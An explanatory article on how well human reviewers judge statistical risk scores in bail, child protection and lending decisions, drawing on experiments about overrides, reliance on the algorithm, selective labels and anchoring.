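# Human review of statistical predictions under time pressure

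## What is a human reviewer of a statistical prediction asked to do?

In human review of a statistical prediction, a model estimates how likely an outcome is for one person, and an employee then decides whether to act on the estimate. The employee may follow the model's recommendation or override it. Courts, child protection agencies, benefit offices, insurers and lenders all work this way, usually with other cases waiting.

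*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties, where a judge makes the first decision about bail. Soon after an arrest, the judge logs into an online system and opens a file with the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge can also search the person's criminal history. There is no hearing, so nobody speaks for either side. For defendants the researchers chose at random, the file also contains the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new offence, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A formula turns these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. The judge then enters a decision.

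When the tool recommended release and the judges could see the recommendation, they still required cash bail in about 72% of cases. In the comparison cases, where they could not see it, their decisions differed from it about 80% of the time. Nobody can tell from the override rate alone whether the judges knew things the tool did not or rejected a lot of good advice.

Other offices make similar decisions. In child protection, a call screener decides whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, make more than 80 such decisions a day (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Welfare agencies use algorithms to determine who is eligible for benefits, the policy scholar Ben Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Insurers score claims, and a claims handler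 pays a suspicious one or sends it for investigation. Lenders score applicants on their risk of not repaying, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. Online platforms flag accounts for spam or abuse and have staff check the bans. Green says such overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

### Risk scores and how to grade them

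A risk score is a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person or case. Some tools display the probability, but many convert it to another form. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years and expresses it on a scale from 1 to 20. Each step covers 5% of the children referred, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5% with the highest estimated risk. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents a version in which about 55% of referrals with a score of 20 ended in removal.

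Interpreting that 55% requires the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group of cases. The settings Vaithianathan and colleagues report for one of their models imply a base rate near 18%, so a score of 20 means roughly three times the usual risk. For bail, Green and Chen (2019) examined 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Of these defendants, 15.0% were rearrested, 20.3% missed court, and 29.8% were rearrested, missed court, or both.

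A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a recommendation. In Allegheny it is 18. If a referral scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, the software defaults to an investigation, and a supervisor has to override the default to close the case. Under a nearly identical rule in 2019, the tool flagged about 24% of referrals. Somewhat under half of the flagged referrals ended in a removal, and the tool did not flag nearly half of all referrals that ended in one. A lower threshold would flag more of the referrals that end in removal, but it would also send investigators to more families who did not need them. Staff followed 61% of automatic flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

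Three measures describe how good the scores themselves are.

A model is calibrated if outcomes happen about as often as it predicts. Out of 200 defendants with a risk score of 30%, for example, about 60 should go on to miss court or commit a new offence. If 90 do, the scores are too low.

Discrimination is the ability to rank people correctly, and its usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Random scores would give an AUC of 50%. The 2019 Allegheny model had an AUC of 76%, so it ranked about one pair in four the wrong way round.

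The Brier score is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.09 if it does not.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose every defendant in Green and Chen's data gets the same forecast, 29.8%. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is about 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for everyone. But its AUC is 50% because it ranks no defendant above another, so no judge could use it to decide whom to release.

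### Three tasks called "review"

Employers and lawmakers use the word "review" for at least three tasks, and a person may be good at one and hopeless at another.

One task is to notice when a score rests on wrong input data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how, after the Allegheny tool launched, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, and call screeners saw scores that differed from the correct ones, usually only slightly. A reviewer who can see the inputs can often resolve such an error immediately. The PSA report makes this possible because it lists the nine values behind the scores and the events in the person's record that produced them. Allegheny's screeners, however, did not know which data the tool used, and staff tried rerunning it with slightly different entries to find out, according to interviews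 that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises.

Reviewers are also asked to add private information, meaning facts that the model lacks. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, child protection teams heard the full account of a call read aloud before one member, typically the supervisor, looked up the score. The text of that account never reaches the state's servers, so the model cannot use it. If a caller mentions that the accused adult has since moved out, the team knows something relevant that the score does not reflect. The team still has to judge how much this changes the risk, and may misjudge it.

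The remaining task is to predict better than the model from the same information, which requires the reviewer to weigh the facts in the file better than the model does. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one dataset that comes close to this. Laypeople read short profiles from Pennsylvania sentencing records and predicted who would be rearrested, with advice from a model fitted to tens of thousands of such records. The model was right in only 67% of the cases, which left many errors to correct, but a person reading the same profile may not be able to find them.

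De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis from forecasting. In diagnosis, such as checking whether a conviction was wrongly recorded, somebody could in principle discover the truth now. In forecasting, such as predicting a person's conduct next year, some uncertainty always remains, and a single outcome proves little about who judged better. Evidence about one task should therefore not be applied to another. An experiment in which volunteers see only the model's inputs cannot show whether a screener who heard the call would help, and a clerk's skill at spotting wrong dates of birth is not evidence of skill at prediction.

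Whichever task the reviewer is given, the review can be nominal, meaning that it takes place on paper but has no real chance of changing a wrong decision. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the time, information, competence and authority to change such a decision, though laws that require human review have their own definitions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives a British example of people without authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Reviewers who do have the power to change a decision may still accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and the paper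 borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says the reviewer must be able to notice a problem and must have the opportunity, ability and resources to act on it.

The EDPS defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves decisions. It seems wiser to separate whether oversight is meaningful from whether it improves decisions, because a reviewer with an hour for each case, the whole file and full authority could still make decisions worse, and whether that happens has to be calculated.

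### When do overrides reduce errors?

Suppose the algorithm's recommendation is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overrides a share *c* of the wrong recommendations (the correct-override rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false-override rate). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as signal detection, a framework from psychology for how people tell a signal from noise. In those terms, *c* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

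If the decision is a yes or a no, overriding a wrong recommendation fixes it and overriding a right one spoils it. Out of *N* cases the reviewer fixes *N* × *e* × *c* and spoils *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, or, rearranged:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

If an algorithm is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones, so *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe an actual agency.

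| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations fixed | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 60% of wrong and 5% of right ones | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Overrides 40% of wrong and 5% of right ones | 40 | 45 | 105 |

The reviewer in the bottom row corrects four in ten wrong recommendations and changes only one in twenty right ones. The office still ends up with more errors than if the reviewer had signed everything unread, because there are so many more right recommendations that the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

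In other words, a reviewer improves on the algorithm only if more than half of all overrides are correct. In the middle row 60 of 105 are, and in the bottom row 40 of 85. The more accurate the algorithm, the higher *c* / *f* has to be for the reviewer to improve on it. If the algorithm is wrong a quarter of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 3, and the reviewer in the bottom row becomes useful. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, the ratio has to exceed 49.

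Berger and colleagues pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on matters from skin cancer to rearrest, which allow a rough comparison. The AI was right 77% of the time, so to improve on it, people had to be about 3.3 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. They disagreed with right advice in 21% of all cases and switched to it in only 34% of those. They disagreed with wrong advice in another 13% of cases and kept their own answer in 80% of those. In every 100 cases, then, they overrode about 10 of the 23 wrong recommendations and about 14 of the 77 right ones, which made them roughly 2.5 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. On average, they would have done better to accept the advice every time. The tasks were very different, though, and in some datasets people with advice did beat the AI alone.

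The arithmetic assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which is often untrue. In Utah, most overrides imposed cash bail on people whom the tool would have released. A good override of this kind prevents a new offence, and a bad one burdens someone who would have caused no trouble. A county that considers one new offence as bad as two needless bail orders should give the reviewer in the bottom row 80 points for good overrides against 45 for bad ones, and keep the reviewer. Even this assumes that bail would have prevented the offence. Imai and colleagues object that an ordinary risk score estimates what happens without an intervention and doesn't show whether the intervention would help.

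It also assumes that the outcomes become known. A judge who demands bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released without it, so nobody can count how many of those overrides were right. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call this the selective labels problem. They got round it in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by randomising the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Comparing the two groups shows how much the judge's error rate differs with and without the recommendation, although neither error rate can be known by itself.

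## Can people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones?

To reduce errors, a reviewer needs some sense of which predictions are accurate. In March 2019, Green and Chen ran an experiment to test whether people have this ability.

### The bail and loan experiment

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded anyone who failed simple checks of attention and understanding. That left 1,156 people who judged criminal defendants and 732 who judged loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Each participant read 40 short profiles, drawn at random from a pool of 300, and estimated the probability that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, or that the borrower would not repay. They answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The researchers knew how every case had turned out because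 courts had released all of the defendants and Lending Club had made all of the loans.

The profiles gave participants almost no information beyond what the algorithm used. They contained all five facts it used about each defendant, such as age and number of prior arrests, and all seven it used about each loan. Defendants' profiles also gave race and gender, which the algorithm did not use. The algorithm was about as accurate as comparable tools in use, which are not very accurate. Its AUC was 66% for defendants and 71% for loans.

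Each participant earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on the Brier score. Green and Chen subtracted this score from 1, so higher numbers in their results are better. Participants could expect the largest bonus by reporting what they really believed, but the incentive was small. Someone who copied the algorithm's prediction for all 40 defendants would have earned about 11 cents more than the average participant who never saw the predictions.

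Chance decided which of six versions of the task a participant got.

| Version | What the participant saw | Score, defendants | Score, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Only the profile | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Prediction | The profile and the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | The same, with the algorithm's prediction already filled in as the answer | No clear difference from Prediction | No clear difference from Prediction |
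| Explanation | The same as Prediction, plus the facts that had pushed the algorithm's estimate up or down | No clear difference from Prediction | No clear difference from Prediction |
| Update | Only the profile at first; after answering, the algorithm's prediction and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | The same as Prediction, plus the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
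| *Algorithm alone* | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the prediction generally helped, but no group did as well as the algorithm. Groups that repeated its prediction more often tended to score better.

About 32% of the 300 defendants missed court or had a new arrest. Someone who knew this and answered 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have averaged about 0.781, better than the people who had both the profile and the algorithm's prediction. With loans, the same answer would have averaged about 0.806, compared with 0.802 for the people who had both.

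The low scores under Feedback were surprising, since one would expect people to learn from outcomes. The share of these participants who gave the same answer as the algorithm fell from 42.9% on their first defendant to an average of 26.4% on the remaining 39. After seeing an outcome, which is always yes or no, many participants apparently began to treat their own forecasts as yes-or-no answers too. They answered 0% about twice as often as before for defendants and almost three times as often for loans.

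Update had the best scores, partly because participants learned from the algorithm as they went. Their first answers about defendants, given before they saw the prediction for that case, averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 in the Baseline group. Revising those answers added another 0.010. Still, Update's advantage over Prediction was very small, at 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for loans.

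### Did participants know when to trust the algorithm?

A person can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have a good idea of where it goes wrong. Green and Chen therefore tested separately whether participants could judge their own accuracy, whether they could judge the algorithm's, and whether they relied on the algorithm more when it was more accurate.

To test whether participants could judge their own accuracy, the researchers asked them at the end how confident they had been in their decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the answers with their scores. Participants also rated the algorithm's accuracy on the same scale. Everyone had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm had done well for some participants and badly for others, and a perceptive participant's rating should have reflected how well it did on their cases.

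Reliance took more work to measure. For each answer, they calculated

reliance = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

where *p* is the participant's prediction, *r* is the algorithm's, and *b* is the average prediction for the same case from people who saw only the profile. (For Update, *b* is the participant's own first answer.) Suppose people without the algorithm put a defendant's risk at 20%, the algorithm puts it at 40%, and a participant who sees this says 30%. Reliance is then 0.5. It is 0 if the participant ignores the algorithm and 1 if the participant adopts its number. Green and Chen then checked whether reliance was higher when the algorithm's prediction had been closer to the outcome.

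Five versions of the task showed the algorithm's prediction, and each had a bail and a loan group, so every test has ten results.

| Ability | Present | No significant relationship | Significant, but the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one's own accuracy | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Rating the algorithm's accuracy | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Relying more on better predictions | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Nine of the 30 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone should produce one or two. Eight of the nine were in the wrong direction. The one result in the right direction came from people who judged loans with an explanation, whereas people who judged defendants with an explanation relied on the algorithm *less* when it was better. But several results only just reached significance, so it is safer to conclude that participants lacked these abilities than that their judgments were systematically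 wrong.

The tests were harder than they look. If the algorithm gives two defendants with identical profiles a 30% risk of failing to appear in court, and only one appears, its prediction scores 0.91 for the one who appears and 0.51 for the other. Nobody who reads the profiles could know to rely on the algorithm more for the first defendant. Even an ideal judge would fail to track this part of the algorithm's accuracy, and it is a large part when outcomes are this uncertain.

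Participants' ratings of the algorithm have a similar problem. Outside the Feedback version, participants did not learn any outcomes, so they could notice that the algorithm was doing badly only if its predictions looked implausible. Feedback participants saw all 40 outcomes, and their ratings still had no relationship with the algorithm's accuracy. This is stronger evidence that people cannot judge accuracy, but the differences they had to notice were only between random samples of predictions from one mediocre model. The experiment therefore does not rule out that people could tell a decent model from a broken one.

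Participants' reliance on the algorithm varied partly with the defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than that of people who didn't see it, participants in the Prediction version moved halfway towards it for black defendants (reliance of 0.50) but only slightly for white defendants (0.12). Reliance was higher for black defendants in all five versions, with the smallest gap (0.07) in Update.

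### Earlier experiments

The same researchers, Green and Chen, had run a simpler version in June 2018, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). In it, 554 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 25 defendants from the same national dataset. A control group saw only the defendants' profiles, and a treatment group also saw the algorithm's predictions. The control group scored 0.756, the treatment group 0.786 and the algorithm 0.807. Of the people who saw the predictions, 23.7% did better than the algorithm over their 25 cases and 64.1% did worse.

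More confident participants had slightly lower scores. Participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no relationship with its real accuracy, even though its average score ranged from 0.69 for one participant's defendants to 0.91 for another's. Green and Chen also found no relationship between participants' ratings of the algorithm's fairness and the gap between its false positive rates for black and white defendants.

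However, participants were fairly good at saying how strongly the algorithm had influenced them. A reviewer interviewed about her work may therefore be able to report accurately that she relies heavily on the score without knowing whether she should.

In the exit survey, 156 people described how they used the algorithm. The 10 who said they simply followed it averaged 0.81, and the 9 who ignored it averaged 0.77. Those who combined it with their own judgement averaged 0.79, whether they started from the algorithm's number (79 people) or their own (58 people). This is weak evidence, because two of the groups are tiny and people chose their own strategies, but it gives no sign that anyone found a way of combining the two that beat simply following the algorithm.

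Research on forecasting had suggested the same long before the work on courts. Green and Chen cite Goodwin and Fildes (1999), a study of how people forecast a series of figures disrupted by special events, as evidence that people cannot distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones. They also cite several papers in which people gave too little weight to an algorithm and preferred their own or other people's judgement, including Lim and O'Connor (1995), a study of how people adjust an initial forecast. Giving good advice too little weight differs from failing to recognise it, but both lower the quality of overrides.

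Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people failed to detect a model's errors, and that they did no better with a simple model than with one whose workings they could not see. In an experiment by Springer and colleagues (2017), people trusted a system that the researchers described as accurate but that produced random information. However, Green and Chen note that in work by Lai and Tan (2019) on detecting deception, people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones.

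### Do the results depend on the design?

Green and Chen's two experiments used the same website and the same pool of court records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports such a test. Its 531 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, judged 40 people whom Pennsylvania courts had sentenced. The participants estimated the probability of a new arrest within three years and said whether one had occurred.

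For the first 14 cases, participants answered yes or no without seeing the algorithm's estimate, and after each answer they learned the outcome and whether they had been right. They then estimated what share of their answers had been right. These estimates correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the next 25 cases, they saw the algorithm's estimates but not the outcomes, and the correlation fell to −0.05. On average, they thought they had got 65.7% of these cases right, but the real figure was 57.5%.

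The 0.49 figure contrasts with Green and Chen's main experiment, where the Feedback group's confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But the 0.49 came from an easier question, since anyone who roughly remembers how many green messages appeared can estimate a share without knowing which cases were difficult. Participants lost this ability once the messages stopped. Bail judges and loan officers get no such messages, and they learn the outcome much later, if at all.

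A software fault in a study by Fogliato and colleagues produced some evidence on whether people notice a run of errors. Because of the fault, 188 participants first saw all the cases that the algorithm had got right, 16 or 17 of them, and then eight or nine in a row that it had got wrong. At the end, 80.3% of them said they trusted the algorithm, compared with 81.5% of 130 participants who saw a similar mixture in random order. Trust in the first group was also no lower at the end than it had been halfway through, before the errors began. The researchers had not assigned people to these groups at random. Participants were not told the outcomes in this part of the study, so they again had only the profiles to go on, as most real reviewers do.

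What participants did respond to was the direction of the advice. Half of them answered before they saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise. When their first yes or no disagreed with the algorithm, they switched to its side 49.8% of the time if it predicted a new arrest and only 14.8% of the time if it predicted none. The algorithm's two kinds of prediction were about equally reliable. The published error rates imply that it was right in about 65% of the cases where it predicted an arrest and about 67% of those where it predicted none. Participants were thus more than three times as willing to accept one kind of advice as the other, for no good reason that the accuracy figures reveal. (They saw the algorithm's percentage and not its yes or no, which may have weakened the effect of its reassuring predictions.)

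The algorithm also appears to have considerable influence when researchers ask for percentages, but little when they ask for yes-or-no answers. Participants who revised moved their percentages 37% of the way to the algorithm's on average, while their yes-or-no agreement with it rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. Researchers can't simply convert one kind of answer into the other, because people predicted an arrest in 26% of the cases where they had put its probability below 50%.

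Fogliato and colleagues did not reproduce two of Green and Chen's results. They found no difference in reliance on the algorithm between black and white offenders, and no benefit from answering before seeing its estimate. Participants who answered first got 57.6% of yes-or-no answers right, compared with 57.4% for those who saw the estimate immediately. However, Fogliato and colleagues counted a result as significant only if *p* was below 0.001, a much stricter standard that the benefit of answering first in Green and Chen's bail task (*p* = 0.041) would not have met. Even so, the two groups' accuracy was so close that a useful effect is unlikely to have been missed because of the stricter standard, so the benefit of answering first seems unreliable.

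The finding that people cannot judge their own performance without learning outcomes has held up better than the claim that they cannot tell good advice from bad. In all three experiments, such people's ratings of their own performance were useless or slightly misleading. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, however, people overrode wrong advice more readily than right advice, though on average not by enough to improve on the AI. But some of those tasks, such as recognising skin cancer, were diagnosis rather than forecasting. On present evidence, people have a weak ability to pick out wrong advice, and it varies by task.

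### Do professionals judge better?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laypeople working quickly for small payments. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the median time per case was 10 seconds, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who began the study had to leave after failing an attention check. Green and Chen accept that their results may not apply to judges and loan officers, though they point to research in which judges fell for many of the same cognitive illusions as other people.

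Fogliato and colleagues expect judges to predict much as their participants did. They see a larger obstacle in judges doing more than predicting. Among the drug offenders in the Pennsylvania data, judges incarcerated 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although similar shares of the two groups (47% and 45%) had a new arrest. A judge who departs from a risk score may be responding to the seriousness of the crime, which would count as an error in an experiment that pays participants for accurate forecasts.

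Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, recruited professionals as well as online workers. The study tested them with a version of RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's justice department has used to assess prisoners since 2010. The participants were 541 online workers and 68 people with relevant backgrounds. Of the 68, 25 were students or practitioners of data science and 43 came from fields such as criminology, psychology and social work, including 39 professionals recruited through the justice department. Each participant judged 11 cases assembled from real records, using 23 risk factors to estimate the risk of a violent offence after release. All the specialists answered first, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their answer.

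The specialists' AUC rose from 64% to 71% when they saw the prediction. The algorithm's AUC was 75% on the cases in the later rounds. In the second round, online workers' AUC rose from 58% to 67% when the tool expressed risk as a probability, and from 61% to 62% when it used a relative score from 0 to 10. So people with relevant training seem to predict better than online workers. They also improve with the algorithm's help, but on average they do not outperform it.

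However, few of the differences were statistically significant, and a person's AUC over 11 cases can change a lot with one answer. A late group of 14 professionals started out less accurate than the other specialists, which Portela and colleagues attributed to the small sample. The control group of 17 online workers in the second round, who never saw a prediction, had an AUC of 65%, so the workers who were about to see one may have put less effort into their first answers. If so, part of the apparent gain from the algorithm came from workers making up for that lack of effort.

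The professionals' higher accuracy also doesn't show that they knew which predictions to accept. Those with a background in criminal justice or related fields revised their answers in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for the data scientists and about 26% for the online workers, but Portela and colleagues did not test whether people revised more when the algorithm was right. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. The online workers were slightly more confident than the specialists but less accurate. After people saw the algorithm's prediction, their accuracy improved but their average confidence hardly changed.

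Thirteen of the specialists later discussed the task in small groups. They said they had slowed down and reconsidered when the algorithm's number was far from their own. The data scientists usually settled on a figure halfway between the two. The criminal justice specialists sometimes did the same, but kept their own prediction when they felt sure of it. Keeping it makes sense if people are more accurate when they are more confident. The laypeople in the experiments were not, and the Catalan study did not test whether the professionals were.

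## Why are statistical predictions hard to judge case by case?

Practice helps only if people find out when they were wrong, and judges and call screeners rarely do with risk scores. They may see thousands of scores over a career without learning which ones to doubt.

### How much does one outcome reveal?

Suppose a tool estimates that a defendant has a 20% risk of missing court, and the judge suspects that the true figure for such people is 30%. The court releases him and he turns up. He had an 80% chance of turning up if the tool was right and a 70% chance if the judge was right, so his appearance is only weak evidence for the tool's figure. A judge who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put the chance that 30% is right at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8), or about 47%. If the defendant had missed court, that chance would have risen to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%.

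To settle the matter, somebody has to count outcomes among many defendants with the same score. If 20% is right, the share of *n* defendants who miss court will still vary around 20% by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*) = 0.4 / √*n*

A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard errors. The gap here is 10 percentage points, so

0.10 = 2 × 0.4 / √*n*

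which gives √*n* = 8 and *n* = 64. Among 64 defendants, about 13 should miss court if the score is right and about 19 if the true risk is 30%. Even with 64 cases, a true risk of 30% would produce a gap of two standard errors only about half the time. If the score were wrong by 5 points instead of 10, the same calculation would require 256 cases.

The 64 cases must all have the same score and a known outcome. To collect that many for one score on its 20-point scale, Allegheny County would have to screen about 1,280 children, then wait two years to see which of the 64 a court removed from home. An office would have to use its records to do this, because no screener could do it from memory.

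A single outcome can make an accurate prediction look wrong. If a tool correctly gives a group of defendants a 20% risk of missing court, one in five of them will still miss it, and each will look like a mistake by the tool. This may be why participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment copied the algorithm less once they began to see outcomes.

### Missing outcomes

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) borrow a distinction from psychology between "kind" learning environments, where people quickly see whether they were right, and "wicked" ones, where they find out late or never. Most of the justice system is a wicked learning environment.

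Often the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome, which is the selective labels problem again. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two examples: a lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same difficulty wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

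Judges see whether defendants reoffend only if they release them, and the people they release are not a representative sample. Suppose 100 defendants each have a risk score of 30%, and the score is right, so 30 of them would commit an offence if released. A perceptive judge uses information the tool lacks to detain 40 people, 20 of whom would have offended. Of the 60 she releases, 10 offend, or about 17%. The score now looks to her like nearly double the real risk, although it was correct for the whole group and the rate is lower among those released because she chose well whom to detain.

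A model trained on such records has the same problem, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes formally. We want the model to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts *X*. It instead learns P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance among people for whom a human decision, *D*, allowed the outcome to be seen. For some groups, the model may have almost no outcomes to learn from. For example, people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial.

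Missing outcomes also affect the two kinds of mistake differently. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may hear about it if that person commits a crime, but won't find out that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. Judges could therefore grow more cautious each year without seeing any evidence that they are too cautious. Researchers can partly correct for missing outcomes, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this is more complicated when the judge sees information that the algorithm lacks. Those are also the cases in which an override is most likely to be justified.

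### Are people's own forecasts a good yardstick?

A reviewer who does not know the outcomes can still compare the score with their own forecast and become suspicious if the two are far apart. This check is sensible if the reviewer forecasts well.

Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) found that laypeople predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. The study's 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of Florida defendants and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Each description gave five facts, such as age and number of earlier offences. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

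Lin and colleagues suspected that the design had made the task easy. Participants saw only a few highly predictive facts, they learned the outcome after every answer, and almost half of the defendants were arrested again. The researchers therefore ran a series of experiments with 645 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They randomly chose which participants learned the outcomes. In one experiment people predicted any new arrest, as before, and in another they predicted an arrest for a violent crime, which is much rarer.

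| Share of forecasts on the right side of 50% | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent crime (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who learned outcomes (last 10 of 50 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| People who did not | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result under the original conditions, but participants did much worse when the outcome was rare and nobody told them how the cases had ended. Although the researchers had repeatedly told everyone the base rate, participants without feedback still got 40 in 100 forecasts of violent crime wrong. At most 11 of those errors could have been arrests they failed to predict, so at least 29 were false alarms. Psychologists call this kind of error base rate neglect. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes a similar error outside the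 laboratory, where people naturally assume that someone who was recently violent will be violent again, although most such people are not.

Anyone could match COMPAS's 89% by answering "no" every time. A better test is whether people and tools can rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues had richer records for two other groups of offenders, whom officials had assessed with a tool called the LSI-R. When participants saw only a few facts about each person, they ranked the offenders about as well as the statistical models did. Ten more facts, about things like employment and drinking, improved the models' rankings but hardly helped the participants.

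In the group with the lowest base rate, 9%, the half whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of the people who later went back to prison, compared with the 50% expected from picking half at random. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. The differences were smaller in the other group, where the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model. A reviewer with a thick file may therefore find more reasons to disagree with the score without predicting any better.

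Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, Farid argues that judges, prosecutors and probation officers accumulate a lot of information about people that laypeople on a website don't have. This is a fair objection to experiments with laypeople, but much of a judge's information doesn't include outcomes, or is subject to the skewed selection described above. The specialists in the Catalan study were also less accurate than the tool, and Lin and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies in which statistical methods predicted a range of outcomes reliably better than people did.

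Dressel also objects that tools with an accuracy of 65% to 70% are not good enough for decisions that can keep people in jail for weeks. She may well be right, but that does not make a reviewer's own forecast a better standard for judging the tools' predictions.

### Anchoring and double counting

When reviewers see the score along with the case file, their own forecasts are no longer independent of it. People who have just seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

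In one experiment, researchers gave two groups of online participants false COMPAS scores and had them rate the same 40 defendants. One group saw scores three points below the real ones and the other saw scores three points above, within the limits of a ten-point scale. The group with the lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.88, and the group with the raised scores gave 5.96. The two false scores for any defendant were at most six points apart, so the difference between the groups' average ratings was at least a third of the average difference between the scores.

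It is reasonable for a score to influence people if they believe it is informative. But these participants could also see the defendant's age, charge and criminal history, and they still followed scores that were much too high or much too low. Real COMPAS scores had been little help in the same researchers' earlier experiment, where participants were right 51.0% of the time with the score and 54.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

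Legal training does not seem to prevent anchoring. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), judges threw a pair of loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a low number gave five months on average, and those who threw a high number gave eight.

A reviewer can also adjust the score for a fact that it already includes. Suppose a defendant would have a 25% risk of missing court if he had a clean record, but he has missed court before, and this doubles the odds. Odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3, and the tool correctly reports a risk of 40%. The judge sees the 40%, then notices the missed court date in the file and doubles the odds again, to 4 to 3. Her estimate is now 57% because she has counted the missed date twice, though each step seemed careful to her.

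To avoid double counting facts already reflected in the prediction, a reviewer would need to know which facts the tool uses and roughly how much weight it gives them. A list of the inputs helps only with identifying the facts. Double counting is also hard to detect from the outside. In Green and Chen's experiments, the profiles repeated the facts the algorithm had used, so participants could easily have counted them twice. But participants who thought the algorithm gave those facts too little weight would have given the same answers.

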